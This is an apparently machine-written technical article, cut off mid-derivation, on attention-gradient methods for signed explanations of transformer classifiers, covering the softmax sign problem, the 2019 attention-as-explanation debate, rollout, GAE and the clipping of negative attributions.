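# Attention-gradient methods for signed explanations of neural network outputs

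## Why can an attention map not show whether an input helped or hurt?

Attention-gradient methods are techniques for explaining the outputs of neural networks that use attention, an operation that gives each piece of the input a share in what the network passes to its next step. Researchers often draw these shares as a heat map over the words of a text or the regions of an image, and read the bright spots as the reason for the output. The shares are never negative, so a heat map can show that a word carried a lot of weight but not whether it raised or lowered the score of the class that the network chose. An attention-gradient method multiplies each share by a gradient, which measures how the score would respond to a small change in that share, and the product can be negative. Users hope to get a signed attribution, which is one number per input that is positive for a supporting input (one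 that raises the score) and negative for an opposing input (one that lowers it), and whose size shows by how much.

### From an input to a class score

Most of these networks are transformers, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). A transformer classifier first splits its input into tokens. In a text, a token is a word or part of a word. In an image, it is a square patch, because the computation attention requires grows with the square of the number of tokens, and single pixels would be far too many. An image of H by W pixels, split into patches of P by P pixels, yields HW/P² tokens (*A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, 2022), so a 224 by 224 image with 16 by 16 patches yields 196. The network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and adds information about the token's position.

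Many classifiers put an extra token, called the classification token, in front of the others to collect information from them. It doesn't represent any word or patch itself. In the vision transformer from *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy et al., 2020), this token's final vector represents the whole image, and a small further network turns that vector into a prediction.

The collecting happens through attention. From each token's vector the network computes three more vectors, using matrices that it learned in training: a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key measures how well the two match. The value holds the content that a token can pass on. If q is the query of the classification token, and k_j is the key of token j, then the attention weight that the classification token gives to token j is

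A_j = exp(q·k_j / √d) / Σ_i exp(q·k_i / √d)

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. (Dividing by √d keeps the dot products from growing so large that nearly all the weight lands on one token.) This function is the softmax. The exponential makes every match score positive, and the division makes the weights sum to 1. The output of the step is the weighted sum of the values:

o = Σ_j A_j v_j

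A head is one such calculation, with its own three matrices. A layer runs several heads in parallel, joins their outputs and sends each token through a small feed-forward network. A residual connection adds the input of each step back to its output, so that a token's earlier content is kept alongside what attention added. The encoder of Vaswani and colleagues had six layers of eight heads, and BERT, a widely used text model, has 144 heads in total. Every head produces a full table of weights, with a row for each token that attends and a column for each token it attends to. An attention map for a classifier usually shows the classification token's row, after some averaging over the heads.

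At the end, the network converts the classification token's vector into a class score, or logit, for each class, and a second softmax turns these scores into probabilities. The gradient of a class score with respect to a quantity inside the network is the rate at which the score would change if that quantity rose slightly while the other quantities in the same step stayed fixed. The score would rise if the gradient is positive and fall if it is negative. Training uses gradients with respect to the learned matrices, and the same single backward pass through the network can also give gradients with respect to the attention weights.

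### Where the sign drops out

Take the simplest case: one layer, one head, and a class score that is a linear function of o. Write w for the vector that the last step uses for the class. Then

s = w·o = Σ_j A_j (w·v_j)

so each token contributes the product of its attention weight and the number w·v_j. The softmax guarantees that the attention weight is positive. Nothing constrains w·v_j, which is positive if the token's value points the same way as w and negative if it points the other way. The whole direction of a token's contribution sits in w·v_j, and the attention map displays only A_j. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, study a classifier very close to this one, with several heads, in which a score above zero means a positive review. They note that an attention map cannot separate words that push the score up from words that push it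 down, whether one takes the average or the maximum over heads. They also point to the case in which w·v_j is zero: the token then has no effect through its value, however much attention it gets. In a deeper network the split into two factors is no longer so clean, but the attention weights remain non-negative in every layer.

A low attention weight means that a token contributes little in whatever direction its value points, not that it opposes the output. Match scores can be negative before the softmax, but a score of −3 becomes exp(−3), about 0.05, before the division, so the token gets a small positive share. An opposing token needs a large share to lower the output score much.

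The raw attention map is also the same for every class, because a single run of the network produces one set of attention weights and the scores for all the classes. A word like "horrible" may raise the score for a negative review and lower the score for a positive one, yet it has only one attention weight in each head.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, give an example from Yelp, a restaurant review that contains both "good service" and "horrible garbage". The model classified the review as negative. The two phrases pull in opposite directions, but raw attention gives both the same sign. So does a variant that multiplies each attention weight by the length of the transformed input vector, because a length is never negative either. Someone who took the map at its word would conclude that praise for the service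 helped to produce the bad verdict. (For text, Liu and colleagues used recurrent and convolutional networks with an attention layer on top, and kept transformers for questions about images. The weights come out of a softmax in both cases, so the difference does not matter here.)

Human readers expect "good service" to make a model's prediction more positive, but whether it did has to be measured, as Liu and colleagues do with a test of signs. The literature on explanation calls an explanation plausible if it matches what people expect and faithful if it reflects what the model did.

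### Plausible and faithful explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. They consider it dangerous to confuse the two. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation for it, and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. If the explanation is convincing but wrong, the judge is probably worse off than with no explanation.

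Asking people whether an explanation looks right does not measure its faithfulness, and an explanation that helps users perform better is not necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon perform better with this system because highlighted punctuation would warn them of wrong answers, but the highlights would not show which words the model used. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, treats this kind of usefulness as a third quality, utility. Sun also describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly and every measure of faithfulness is a proxy.

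The usual proxy is a removal test, which deletes or masks some inputs and compares the change in output with what the explanation implied. Sun describes two common versions. Comprehensiveness checks whether the model becomes less confident in its prediction when the highlighted tokens are removed, and sufficiency checks whether the prediction stays the same when only the highlighted tokens remain. Liu and colleagues remove a token in three ways (cutting it out of the sequence, setting its attention weight to zero, or replacing it with a neutral mask) and average the results. All of these can give the model inputs unlike anything in its training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore defines faithful attributions as those that predict the effects of interventions of a kind the model was trained to handle.

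A removal test can check direction as well as importance. If "good service" opposed the negative verdict, removing it should raise the score for "negative". According to Liu and colleagues, earlier evaluations of faithfulness ignored direction and checked only whether large weights went with large effects.

Attention is appealing partly because it seems to need no such testing. The model computed these weights and used them, so displaying them seems to show directly what the model did. A post hoc explanation comes from a separate calculation on the trained model, outside its normal forward pass. Gradient methods are post hoc in this sense, and so is LIME, which removes words at random and fits a simple linear model to the resulting outputs. An attention-gradient product combines the two kinds, since the attention weights come from the forward pass and the gradient is computed afterwards.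 However, researchers use the term "post hoc" differently. Lopardo and colleagues contrast attention with post hoc methods, while Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, count attention maps as post hoc too, because they only observe a trained model and do not intervene in it.

An attention weight does not faithfully explain the result just because it took part in the calculation, since the result also depends on the factor w·v_j. Jacovi and Goldberg advise testing the claim that a method is "inherently interpretable" like any other claim, and they cite attention as a case where tests had cast doubt on it.

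### The dispute of 2019

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) worked mainly with BiLSTMs, recurrent networks that process a text in both directions, with an attention layer on top. They first compared attention weights with gradients, using a rank correlation where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. The averages ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across datasets and classes. With a much simpler encoder that handles each word separately, they ranged from 0.48 to 0.84, which suggests that the BiLSTM correlations are low because the network mixes information between words before attention is applied. Jain and Wallace then looked for different attention weights that would leave the prediction unchanged, and often found them. In one negative film review, they moved the attention from "waste" to "was" and the output stayed at 0.01, so they argued that the two words could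 not both be responsible for it.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's correlations but rejected their inference from the swapped weights. Jain and Wallace had searched for new weights separately for each text, without the component that normally computes them, so a trained model might never produce such weights. The existence of another explanation also does not make the original one false. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained entire models to imitate the original predictions with different attention. This worked, but the weights could not differ as much from the originals. When they used the substitute weights to guide a simple word-by-word network on film reviews, its F1 score (a measure of accuracy) was 0.700, compared with 0.905 with the original weights and 0.863 with equal weights. The original weights had evidently captured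 something about the words, although the substitutes did just as well on one of the four datasets, which contained anemia records. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention explains a prediction depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one.

Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to the swapped weights seems right, but it defends attention as an explanation less than their title suggests, since their own trained models show that similar predictions can go with quite different attention. The lasting result, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) puts it, is that the output does not uniquely determine the attention pattern. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) calls the broader question contested and notes that the early studies mostly covered encoder models that classify text, rather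 than generative language models.

Neither side examined whether a word pushed the output toward or away from the predicted class. Jain and Wallace took the absolute value of each gradient before computing the correlation. When they removed words one at a time, they recorded the change in output as a distance, which has no sign. A word that strongly opposed the predicted class therefore counted as important, and heavy attention on it counted in favor of attention as an explanation. Even perfect correlations would not have resolved the ambiguity in the restaurant review. Wiegreffe and Pinter also compared predictions by distance. In their word-by-word network, the attention weights set only how much each word counted, and the network learned separately which way each word should push the prediction.

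Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, observed that the 2019 papers in effect defined an explanation as a pointer to the most important tokens, and asked why anyone should use attention to find them when other methods exist for that purpose. Some later work also considered the direction of a token's effect. Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022), in *Is Attention Explanation?*, describe a study by Sun and Lu that gives each token an attention score and a polarity score, which measures its tendency towards the positive or negative class. But a word's polarity score is the same in every text, so it cannot show how "good service" affected the output for a particular review.

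## How does multiplying attention by its gradient give a direction?

In the one-head classifier from the previous section, each token adds A_j(w·v_j) to the class score, but an attention map shows only A_j. The derivative of the score with respect to A_j is w·v_j, so multiplying the attention weight by its gradient gives the token's contribution, including its sign. If the network has more steps after the head, this product is only an estimate of the contribution.

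### The derivation for one head

The output of the head is o = Σ_j A_j v_j. If A_j rises by a small amount ε and the other weights stay as they are, o moves by εv_j. The effect on the class score s depends on everything the network does after the head, and the gradient ∂s/∂o describes that effect for small moves. The chain rule puts the two steps together:

∇A_j = ∂s/∂A_j = v_j · ∂s/∂o

When the last step is linear, ∂s/∂o is the vector w, and ∇A_j equals w·v_j. When more layers follow the head, a backward pass computes ∂s/∂o. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*, do the same derivation with the training loss in place of the class score. Their signs are reversed, because a positive gradient of the loss means that more attention to the token would make the prediction worse.

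The gradient is only a rate, so a token that gets almost no attention can still have a large one, although it contributes almost nothing. Multiplying by A_j turns the rate into an amount. To first order (that is, treating the score as a straight line in A_j),

s with A_j set to zero ≈ s − A_j∇A_j

so the product A_j∇A_j estimates how far the score would fall if one set this weight to zero and left the others alone. If the product is negative, the estimate is that the score would rise. For the linear classifier the estimate is exact; in deeper networks it can be wrong, sometimes in sign. Since A_j is never negative, the sign of the product always comes from the gradient, and the attention weight only scales it. Applied to a whole table of weights, the method multiplies each entry by its own gradient, which people write as A⊙∇A.

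### A review of three tokens

Take a film review that consists of the tokens "great", "awful" and "film", and a class score for "positive". The head gives them attention weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Their values push the score by +2, −3 and +0.1 per unit of attention; these are the numbers w·v_j, and so also the gradients. The score is

0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × (−3) + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.12

and the three terms of this sum are the attention-gradient products: +1.00, −0.90 and +0.02.

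The product for "awful" is negative and nearly cancels the product for "great". The attention map alone doesn't show the sign, so someone who had only the map would take "awful" for the second most important reason to call the review positive. "Film" gets a fifth of the attention, but its product is close to zero. The gradients alone make "awful" look 1.5 times as strong as "great", because they don't account for the head giving "awful" less attention.

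Suppose the network has a second class, "negative", whose vector is −w. For that class, all three products change sign but the attention weights stay the same. In a classifier with many classes, each class has its own vector, so a token can support several classes at once or oppose them all. The products therefore apply to one class, which we have to choose before calculating them.

### Before or after the softmax

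So far, one attention weight changed while the others stayed fixed. The network itself can't do this: because its weights sum to 1, the others rise if one falls. What the network sets separately for each token is the match score before the softmax, e_j = q·k_j/√d. Raising e_j increases A_j and takes attention away from the other tokens in proportion to what they have:

∂A_k/∂e_j = A_k(1 − A_j) if k = j, and −A_kA_j otherwise

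Putting this into the chain rule and collecting terms gives the gradient before the softmax:

∂s/∂e_j = A_j(∇A_j − Σ_k A_k∇A_k)

The sum in the brackets is the average gradient, weighted by attention. A token counts as supporting by this measure if its gradient is above that average, rather than above zero. In the example the average is 0.12, and the results are +0.940 for "great", −0.936 for "awful" and −0.004 for "film", whose sign has flipped from positive to negative.

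Both signs are correct, but for different kinds of removal. Setting the weight of "film" to zero lowers the score from 0.12 to 0.10. Rescaling the remaining weights, 0.5 and 0.3, to sum to 1 gives 0.625 for "great" and 0.375 for "awful". The score is then 1.25 − 1.125 = 0.125, which is 0.005 higher than the original score. "Film" adds a little to the score, but its share of attention adds slightly more when it is redistributed to the other two words.

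Wahba, Iyengar and colleagues (2026), in *WISH*, derive the general rule for vision-language models, which generate text about images. They block a head's attention to some image patches by setting the match scores to minus infinity, after which the softmax spreads the freed attention over the remaining tokens. For a single token, the estimated fall in score is

A_j(∇A_j − Σ_k A_k∇A_k) / (1 − A_j)

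The numerator is the gradient before the softmax. The denominator is positive, so the sign is the same, although the size can differ a good deal:

| Token | Attention weight | Gradient | Product (fall in score if only this weight goes to zero) | Gradient before the softmax | Fall in score after removal and rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | 0.5 | +2 | +1.00 | +0.940 | +1.880 |
| awful | 0.3 | −3 | −0.90 | −0.936 | −1.337 |
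| film | 0.2 | +0.1 | +0.02 | −0.004 | −0.005 |

Wahba and colleagues checked their estimate against exact blocking in six models, with roughly 900 to 1,100 words per model. For each word, they ranked all the heads by the estimated fall in score and by the measured fall, and the median rank correlation was above 0.999 in every model. The conditions were favorable, because they read the word's score directly off the layer that contained the head, so no later layers could distort the effect, and they blocked only patches with positive estimates. The check supports using the formula to rank heads, but it doesn't test the signs of single tokens in the final output. Exact blocking took 1.4 to 1.5 times as long as the estimate for single words, and 10.7 to 12.7 times as long in batches of 1,024 words.

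The product and the gradient before the softmax disagree in sign exactly when a token's gradient lies between zero and the average. That range is narrow in the example, from 0 to 0.12, but it can be wide in a one-sided text. Suppose a review contains only "great" and "fun", with equal attention and pushes of +2 and +1. The score is 1.5. The product for "fun" is +0.5, but its gradient before the softmax is −0.25, because without "fun" all the attention would go to "great" and the score would rise to 2. Few readers would accept "fun" as evidence against a positive verdict. But the gradients before the softmax always sum to zero, so unless all of them are zero, at least one token is marked as opposing, even when the text contains only praise.

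One argument against the product is that its sign for a weak token can depend on how training happened to divide a constant between the values and the final step. Because the weights sum to 1, adding the same vector to every value moves the head's output by that vector, whatever the weights are. If we lowered all three pushes in the first example by 0.15 and added 0.15 to the score at the end, the network would give the same scores as before for every input. But the push of "film" would become −0.05, and its product would change from +0.02 to −0.01. The gradients before the softmax would not change, because subtracting the average cancels the shift.

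The product is suited to splitting up the score that the head produced, and the gradient before the softmax is suited to finding out what the head would do without the token. A test that removes a word from the text is closer to the second case, because the softmax then runs over only the remaining tokens. The product for "film" would fail such a test, although it correctly gives the word's contribution to the sum. The choice of method doesn't change the sign for "great" or "awful".

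### The first rankings by gradient

Ghaeini, Fern and Tadepalli used attention gradients early on, in *Interpreting Recurrent and Attention-Based Neural Models* (2018). Their network judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They paired "A kid is playing in the garden" with three other sentences, one for each answer. The network got all three right, and its attention maps looked much alike, but the gradients differed. For the contradiction, one of the strongest gradients was for the match between "is playing" and "taking a nap". They took the gradient before the softmax and used its absolute value, so their maps showed how strongly a match affected the answer but not in which direction.

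Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, kept the sign and also multiplied the gradient by the attention weight. They wanted to test whether large attention weights mark the items that a decision depends on, and they used the product as a ranking to compare with attention, not as a new explanation method. Their test removes items one at a time from the top of a ranking until the network's decision changes. If the decision changes after fewer removals with another ranking, the attention weights can't have identified the smallest set of items that the decision needs.

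Serrano and Smith trained 24 text classifiers on four datasets of questions sorted by topic from Yahoo Answers and reviews with ratings from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp. Half of the networks had a single attention layer over all the words. The other half first combined words into sentences and then applied attention to the sentences. Each network had a recurrent encoder that processes the whole sequence, a convolutional encoder that mixes each item only with its neighbors, or no encoder before the attention. To remove an item, they set its weight in the last attention layer to zero and rescaled the rest. Without rescaling, the layer's output would shrink towards zero in a way that never occurred during training.

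They compared four orders of removal: random, by attention weight, by gradient and by the product of the two. In networks with an encoder, the gradient order usually changed the decision after far fewer removals than the attention order. In all 16 of these networks, it was faster at least 1.6 times as often as it was slower. The product order often needed slightly fewer removals than the gradient order. In networks without an encoder, the attention order did about as well as the gradient order or better, but the product order often needed fewer removals than either.

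A second test removed only the top item of each ranking, and multiplying made more of a difference. In all 24 networks, removing the top item by product changed the decision more often than removing the top item by attention. Removing the top item by gradient alone changed the decision less often than removing the top item by attention in 14 of the networks. This is expected if the gradient is a rate, because the item with the steepest gradient may have so little attention that removing it hardly matters.

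These results support the product as a measure of importance, but they are weaker evidence about its sign. Removing items in order of attention removes a strongly weighted opposing item early, which strengthens the decision and delays the change, while removing them in order of the product leaves that item until last. This may explain part of the product's advantage, but Serrano and Smith did not separate it from the effect of size or test whether removing items with negative products made the network more confident. The product also estimates the effect of removing an item without rescaling the remaining attention weights, whereas their test rescales them. They took the gradient of the winning class's probability, not of its logit, and the two can differ in sign. A token that raises the winning logit but raises the rival logits by more has a positive gradient for the logit and a negative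 one for the probability.

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, used the same three rankings on five datasets and five kinds of encoder, including BERT. They deleted words from the text itself instead of changing the attention weights, which is a harder test, because the encoder then computes new vectors for all the remaining words. They tried two ways to compute match scores, an additive formula and the scaled dot product that transformers use. These are their averages for ordinary networks:

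| Ranking | Decisions changed by deleting the top word (additive / dot product) | Share of words deleted before the decision changes (additive / dot product) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 8.4% / 5.4% | 44% / 60% |
| Gradient | 8.2% / 6.9% | 36% / 42% |
| Product | 11.7% / 8.2% | 32% / 41% |

The product comes first in every column, but about a third of a text or more must still be deleted before the decision changes. Much of this is due to the encoder. With a simple encoder that processes each word separately, the share deleted was 41% for attention and 17% for the product. With BERT, it was 59% for attention and 52% for both the gradient and the product. BERT, like Jain and Wallace's BiLSTMs, mixes the words before the attention layer on top, so each weight there applies to a position that already contains parts of many words. Serrano and Smith had found the same pattern, with the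 decisions of their recurrent networks often changing much later than those of networks that look only at nearby words.

Chrysostomou and Aletras responded by changing the network to multiply each word's vector by a learned score that is the same for that word in every text. With the simplest version, the shares for the product fell from 32% to 17% and from 41% to 21%. The improvement comes from training a network that is easier to explain, so it doesn't help explain an existing one. Neither paper tested the product on the attention heads inside a transformer, where most later methods apply it.

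Serrano and Smith ranked items by the product of attention and its gradient in 2019. Chefer and colleagues published GAE, a method for whole transformers, in 2021, and Cui, Fan and Chen (2026), in *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient*, write that it was the first to correct attention maps with gradients. Liu and colleagues, who call the product AttGrad, cite Serrano and Smith as well as Chrysostomou and Aletras for it.

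### Is it a post hoc method?

Multiplying attention by its gradient is a post hoc method because it requires choosing a class and running a backward pass for it, and the network needs neither to make its prediction. *GRAF-VLA* (2026), a paper on models that control robots, also lists GAE under post hoc explanation. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) describes Grad-SAM, which multiplies attention weights by their gradients after setting negative gradients to zero, as a gradient-based explanation with attention added.

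The one-head classifier is the best case for the opposite view. Its products are the terms that the network adds up, and they can be found without a backward pass by computing w·v_j directly. Kadem and Zheng call a model "inherently interpretable" only if its structure is the explanation, as in a linear model with visible coefficients. The one-head classifier comes close, but its coefficients are attention weights, which change with every text.

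*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) describes a similar score for large language models, computed by projecting what a head adds from each earlier position onto the output direction of the answer token. If the head's output reaches the final logits directly, this projection follows the leading term of the gradient. The score requires no backward pass, but it leaves out whatever later layers do with the head's output.

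The sign can also depend on which output the user chooses to explain. Cui and colleagues usually take the gradient of one class's logit, but in some experiments they use the difference between two logits, divided by the first. If the gradient for "film" is +0.1 for the score of "positive" and +0.4 for the score of a rival class, the product is 0.2 × 0.1 = +0.02 for the score of "positive" but 0.2 × (0.1 − 0.4) = −0.06 for its lead over the rival. The attention weights are the same in both cases, and the forward pass doesn't determine which sign a user should report.

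The product of attention and its gradient is a post hoc explanation built from quantities inside the network. Unlike LIME, it needs no altered inputs, but it relies on the gradient at a single point to predict the effect of removing a whole attention weight.

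## How are heads and layers combined, and why do most methods discard negative values?

The attention-gradient product gives one signed number for each attention weight. BERT has 144 tables of these weights, and from the second layer onwards their columns no longer stand for single words. To get one number per input, a method has to merge the heads of each layer and trace the result back through the layers below. Most methods set negative values to zero during this process, which is called clipping, so their maps contain no negative values even though the products are signed.

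### Rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed rollout, which traces attention back to the input without gradients. They average the attention tables of layer l over its heads, giving a matrix M_l. The residual connection also carries each token's old content forward, and they represent this by mixing in the identity matrix I, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere:

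Â_l = 0.5 M_l + 0.5 I

Then they multiply the matrices of all L layers:

rollout = Â_L · … · Â_2 · Â_1

Each entry of the result is a sum over paths. Suppose the classification token gives position i a weight of 0.4 in layer 2, and position i gives a certain word a weight of 0.3 in layer 1. After halving, this path contributes 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03, which rollout adds to the contributions of all other paths from that word to the classification token. The entries are never negative and each row still sums to 1, so each row is again a set of shares.

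Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether the missing verb of a sentence is singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with a marker for an unknown word and measured the effect on the probability of the correct answer. Rollout's rank correlation with this effect was 0.71. Raw attention's was 0.29 in the last layer but 0.69 in the first, where positions still correspond to words. On a sentiment classifier, where they compared the maps with input gradients instead, rollout reached only 0.13 and raw attention 0.09. Abnar and Zuidema advise caution because rollout rests on many simplifying assumptions. With similar caution, *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) uses "influence" only for what the rollout matrix encodes, not for how the network's internal vectors change.

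The rollout formula does not include the class. In one of Abnar and Zuidema's examples, the subject is "article" and the plural noun "systems" comes just before the missing verb. The model correctly chose the singular, and rollout gave high weights to both nouns, although "systems" would be expected to favour the plural. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes that the rollout map is the same whichever class has the highest score, but still uses it as a direct readout of how attention routes information.

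### Transformer Attribution and GAE

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, objected that rollout mixes positive and negative contributions, so a token can get a high score when its contributions should have cancelled out. Their method, Transformer Attribution, starts with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the score of a chosen class backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs of each step. This gives each attention weight a relevance value P, which the method multiplies by the weight's gradient. It sets negative products to zero and averages the results over the heads in each layer. It then adds the identity matrix to each layer's average and multiplies the layers' matrices together, as in rollout.

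GAE, from Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, replaces P with the attention weight itself. For an ordinary transformer classifier, it works as follows:

1. Start with R = I, since each token contains only itself before the first layer.
2. In each layer, compute Ā = mean over heads of (∇A ⊙ A)⁺, where the plus sign means clipping at zero.
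3. Update R ← R + Ā·R, and repeat for the next layer.
4. After the last layer, read off the row of the classification token.

R + Ā·R equals (I + Ā)·R, so the loop multiplies one matrix per layer, as the other two methods do. The first R in step 3 stands for the residual connection. When Chefer and colleagues left this R out for LXMERT, a model that answers questions about images, the ranking of the text tokens became useless. Accuracy fell equally fast whether they removed tokens from the top or the bottom of the ranking.

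The order of clipping and averaging affects the result. If a token's product is +0.3 in one head and −0.5 in the other, clipping first gives a mean of 0.15, while averaging first gives −0.1, which is then clipped to 0. The formula for Transformer Attribution is ambiguous about the order, but the GAE paper says that both methods clip first.

Both papers include the same test on a vision transformer and the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, although the GAE paper uses it only for comparison with earlier methods and concentrates on models that combine text and images or detect objects. They masked more and more of each image, starting either with the pixels that the map ranked highest or with those it ranked lowest, and measured the area under the accuracy curve. A good map gives a small area in the first case and a large one in the second. These were the results in 2021, with maps for the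 class that the model predicted:

| Method | Highest-ranked pixels first (lower is better) | Lowest-ranked pixels first (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, last layer | 23.99 | 45.55 |
| Rollout | 20.05 | 53.10 |
| Transformer Attribution | 17.03 | 54.16 |
| GAE | 17.32 | 54.61 |

Chefer and colleagues concluded that relevance propagation, which needs special code for every type of layer, is unnecessary. Tracing the result through the layers also matters less than one might expect, since they still got 18.01 and 52.43 with only the last layer of Transformer Attribution. Both methods improved slightly when they used the correct class instead of the predicted one, which is some evidence that the maps depend on the class.

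Grad-CAM, a method from convolutional networks that weights internal feature maps by their gradients, scored 34.06 and 41.52, worse than rollout and raw attention. But a transformer has no obvious feature map, and *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026) lists six things that a transformer version may use instead, including token vectors, attention tables and attention outputs. Chefer and colleagues used the last layer's attention tables. The supplement to *LeGrad* reports 26.89 and 43.17 for Grad-CAM with token vectors on the same kind of model.

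### Four other ways to combine them

*Grad-SAM* (Barkan, Hauon and colleagues, 2021) clips negative gradients to zero before multiplying them by the attention weights. Since attention weights are never negative, this gives the same values as clipping the product. Grad-SAM therefore differs from GAE only in that it averages these values over layers, heads and positions instead of multiplying layers together.

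AGCAM, from *Attention Guided CAM* (Leem and Seo, 2024), replaces the softmax in the map with a sigmoid, which converts each match score separately to a value between 0 and 1. This keeps a few very bright background patches from dominating the picture. But a match score of 0 always becomes 0.5, even if the softmax gave the patch almost no attention, so the product no longer estimates what the weight contributed.

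*LeGrad* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2024) leaves out the attention weight and averages the clipped gradients. It also computes a separate class score from each layer's token vectors, so that a layer's gradient doesn't depend on the layers after it. The drawback is that a patch can rank high with hardly any attention.

*GradToken* (Cheng, Liang and colleagues, 2025) takes the gradient of the class score with respect to the classification token's query in the last layer and computes its dot product with each patch's key. It then spreads these signed values over the patches using the average attention of the lower layers, and clips only at the end, separately for each head.

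| Method | What it multiplies in a head | How it combines layers | Where it clips | Signs in the final map? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | Nothing (attention only) | Multiplies | Nowhere | No |
| Transformer Attribution | Propagated relevance × gradient | Multiplies | Product, before averaging heads | No |
| GAE | Attention × gradient | Multiplies | Product, before averaging heads | No |
| Grad-SAM | Attention × gradient | Averages | Gradient | No |
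| AGCAM | Sigmoid of match score × gradient | Adds | Gradient | No |
| LeGrad | Nothing (gradient only) | Averages | Gradient | No |
| GradToken | Key × gradient of the query | Last layer × average attention of lower layers | Each head, at the end | No |

On the ImageNet test, with maps for the predicted class, the *LeGrad* supplement reports 15.20 and 54.72 for LeGrad, and Cheng and colleagues report 15.97 and 58.37 for GradToken. Both methods beat GAE, though neither multiplies gradients from different layers. Bousselham and colleagues also tested rollout on a much larger vision transformer, with 2.5 billion parameters. Accuracy stayed higher when they masked rollout's highest-ranked pixels first (48.72) than when they masked its lowest-ranked pixels first (38.44), the opposite of what a useful ranking would produce.

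### The stated reasons for clipping

Chefer and colleagues say little about why they clip negative values. In the Transformer Attribution paper, they say they want to keep what resembles positive relevance, and they simply do the same in the GAE paper. Leem and Seo likewise want to show only positive contributions to the class. That is a choice about what to display, and a second map could just as easily show the negative values.

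Barkan and colleagues give a fuller reason for discarding negative values. They found that many attention weights in BERT are close to zero and have negative gradients. The product of each such weight and its gradient is tiny, but together these products can outweigh the few large positive ones. To test this, they kept only the highest-ranked 20% or 30% of the tokens in a text, masked the rest and measured how well BERT still classified it. On IMDB film reviews, the F1 score was 0.949 with negative values clipped to zero, 0.743 without clipping and 0.837 with raw attention. On news articles, the corresponding scores were 0.921, 0.778 and 0.855. Without clipping, multiplying by the gradient ranked tokens worse than attention alone on these two datasets, though slightly better on the other two (0.810 against 0.801, and 0.636 against 0.632). The clipped version scored highest on all four.

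Cheng and colleagues saw a similar problem between heads. When they explained the class "dog" in one picture of a dog, six of the twelve heads had negative values over the dog, and averaging all the heads gave negative values over the whole animal. Clipping each head's negative values before averaging raised the overlap between the map and the object's true outline from 51.32% to 68.24% across a set of labelled images.

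The *LeGrad* supplement describes a more gradual test, which multiplies negative gradients by a factor between 0 and 1 instead of deleting them:

| Share of the negative values kept | Highest-ranked pixels first (lower is better) | Lowest-ranked pixels first (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (clipping) | 15.23 | 54.48 |
| 0.1 | 15.39 | 54.33 |
| 0.5 | 15.84 | 53.25 |
| 0.7 | 16.33 | 52.96 |
| 1 (no clipping) | 16.80 | 52.01 |

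The results get steadily worse as more of the negative values return, although the total difference is modest.

Clipping helped in all three experiments, but cancellation is not an error in itself. In a network with one layer and a linear last step, the class score is a sum over both heads and tokens. A token that contributes +0.3 in one head and −0.5 in another lowers the score by 0.2, yet clipping gives it a positive value. A clipped map contains only supporting evidence, but it can therefore highlight inputs that lower the score overall. This also complicates Chefer and colleagues' objection to rollout, because clipping before averaging, like rollout, prevents contributions from cancelling out.

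The outlines in GradToken's test can't show whether negative values measure opposition to a class, since a head that uses the dog as evidence against "dog" still helps to locate it. The masking tests are stronger evidence. If the negative values marked patches that opposed the class, masking those patches first should keep accuracy high, and a signed map should beat a clipped one. LeGrad's signed map did worse than its clipped one, so its negative values were probably poor measures of opposition. Barkan and colleagues' many small negative products may come from the constant described in the previous section. If all the values in a head share a component that lowers the class score, every token gets a negative amount in proportion to its attention, regardless of its content. Clipping doesn't solve this problem, because the constant also affects which products fall below zero.

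### Multiplying layers counts signs twice

The formulas give another reason to clip negative values in methods that multiply layers. The gradient in an early layer already includes the effect of everything after it, so multiplying it by a later layer's gradient counts the later effect and its sign twice.

Take two layers with one head each, keep the attention weights fixed and leave out the residual connections. In layer 1, position i gives word j a weight of a_ij, and in layer 2 the classification token gives position i a weight of b_i. Let p_j be the push of word j on the class score after it has passed through both layers. The score is

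s = Σ_i Σ_j b_i a_ij p_j

so the path from word j through position i contributes c_ij = b_i a_ij p_j. The gradient with respect to a_ij is b_i p_j, and the attention-gradient product in layer 1 is

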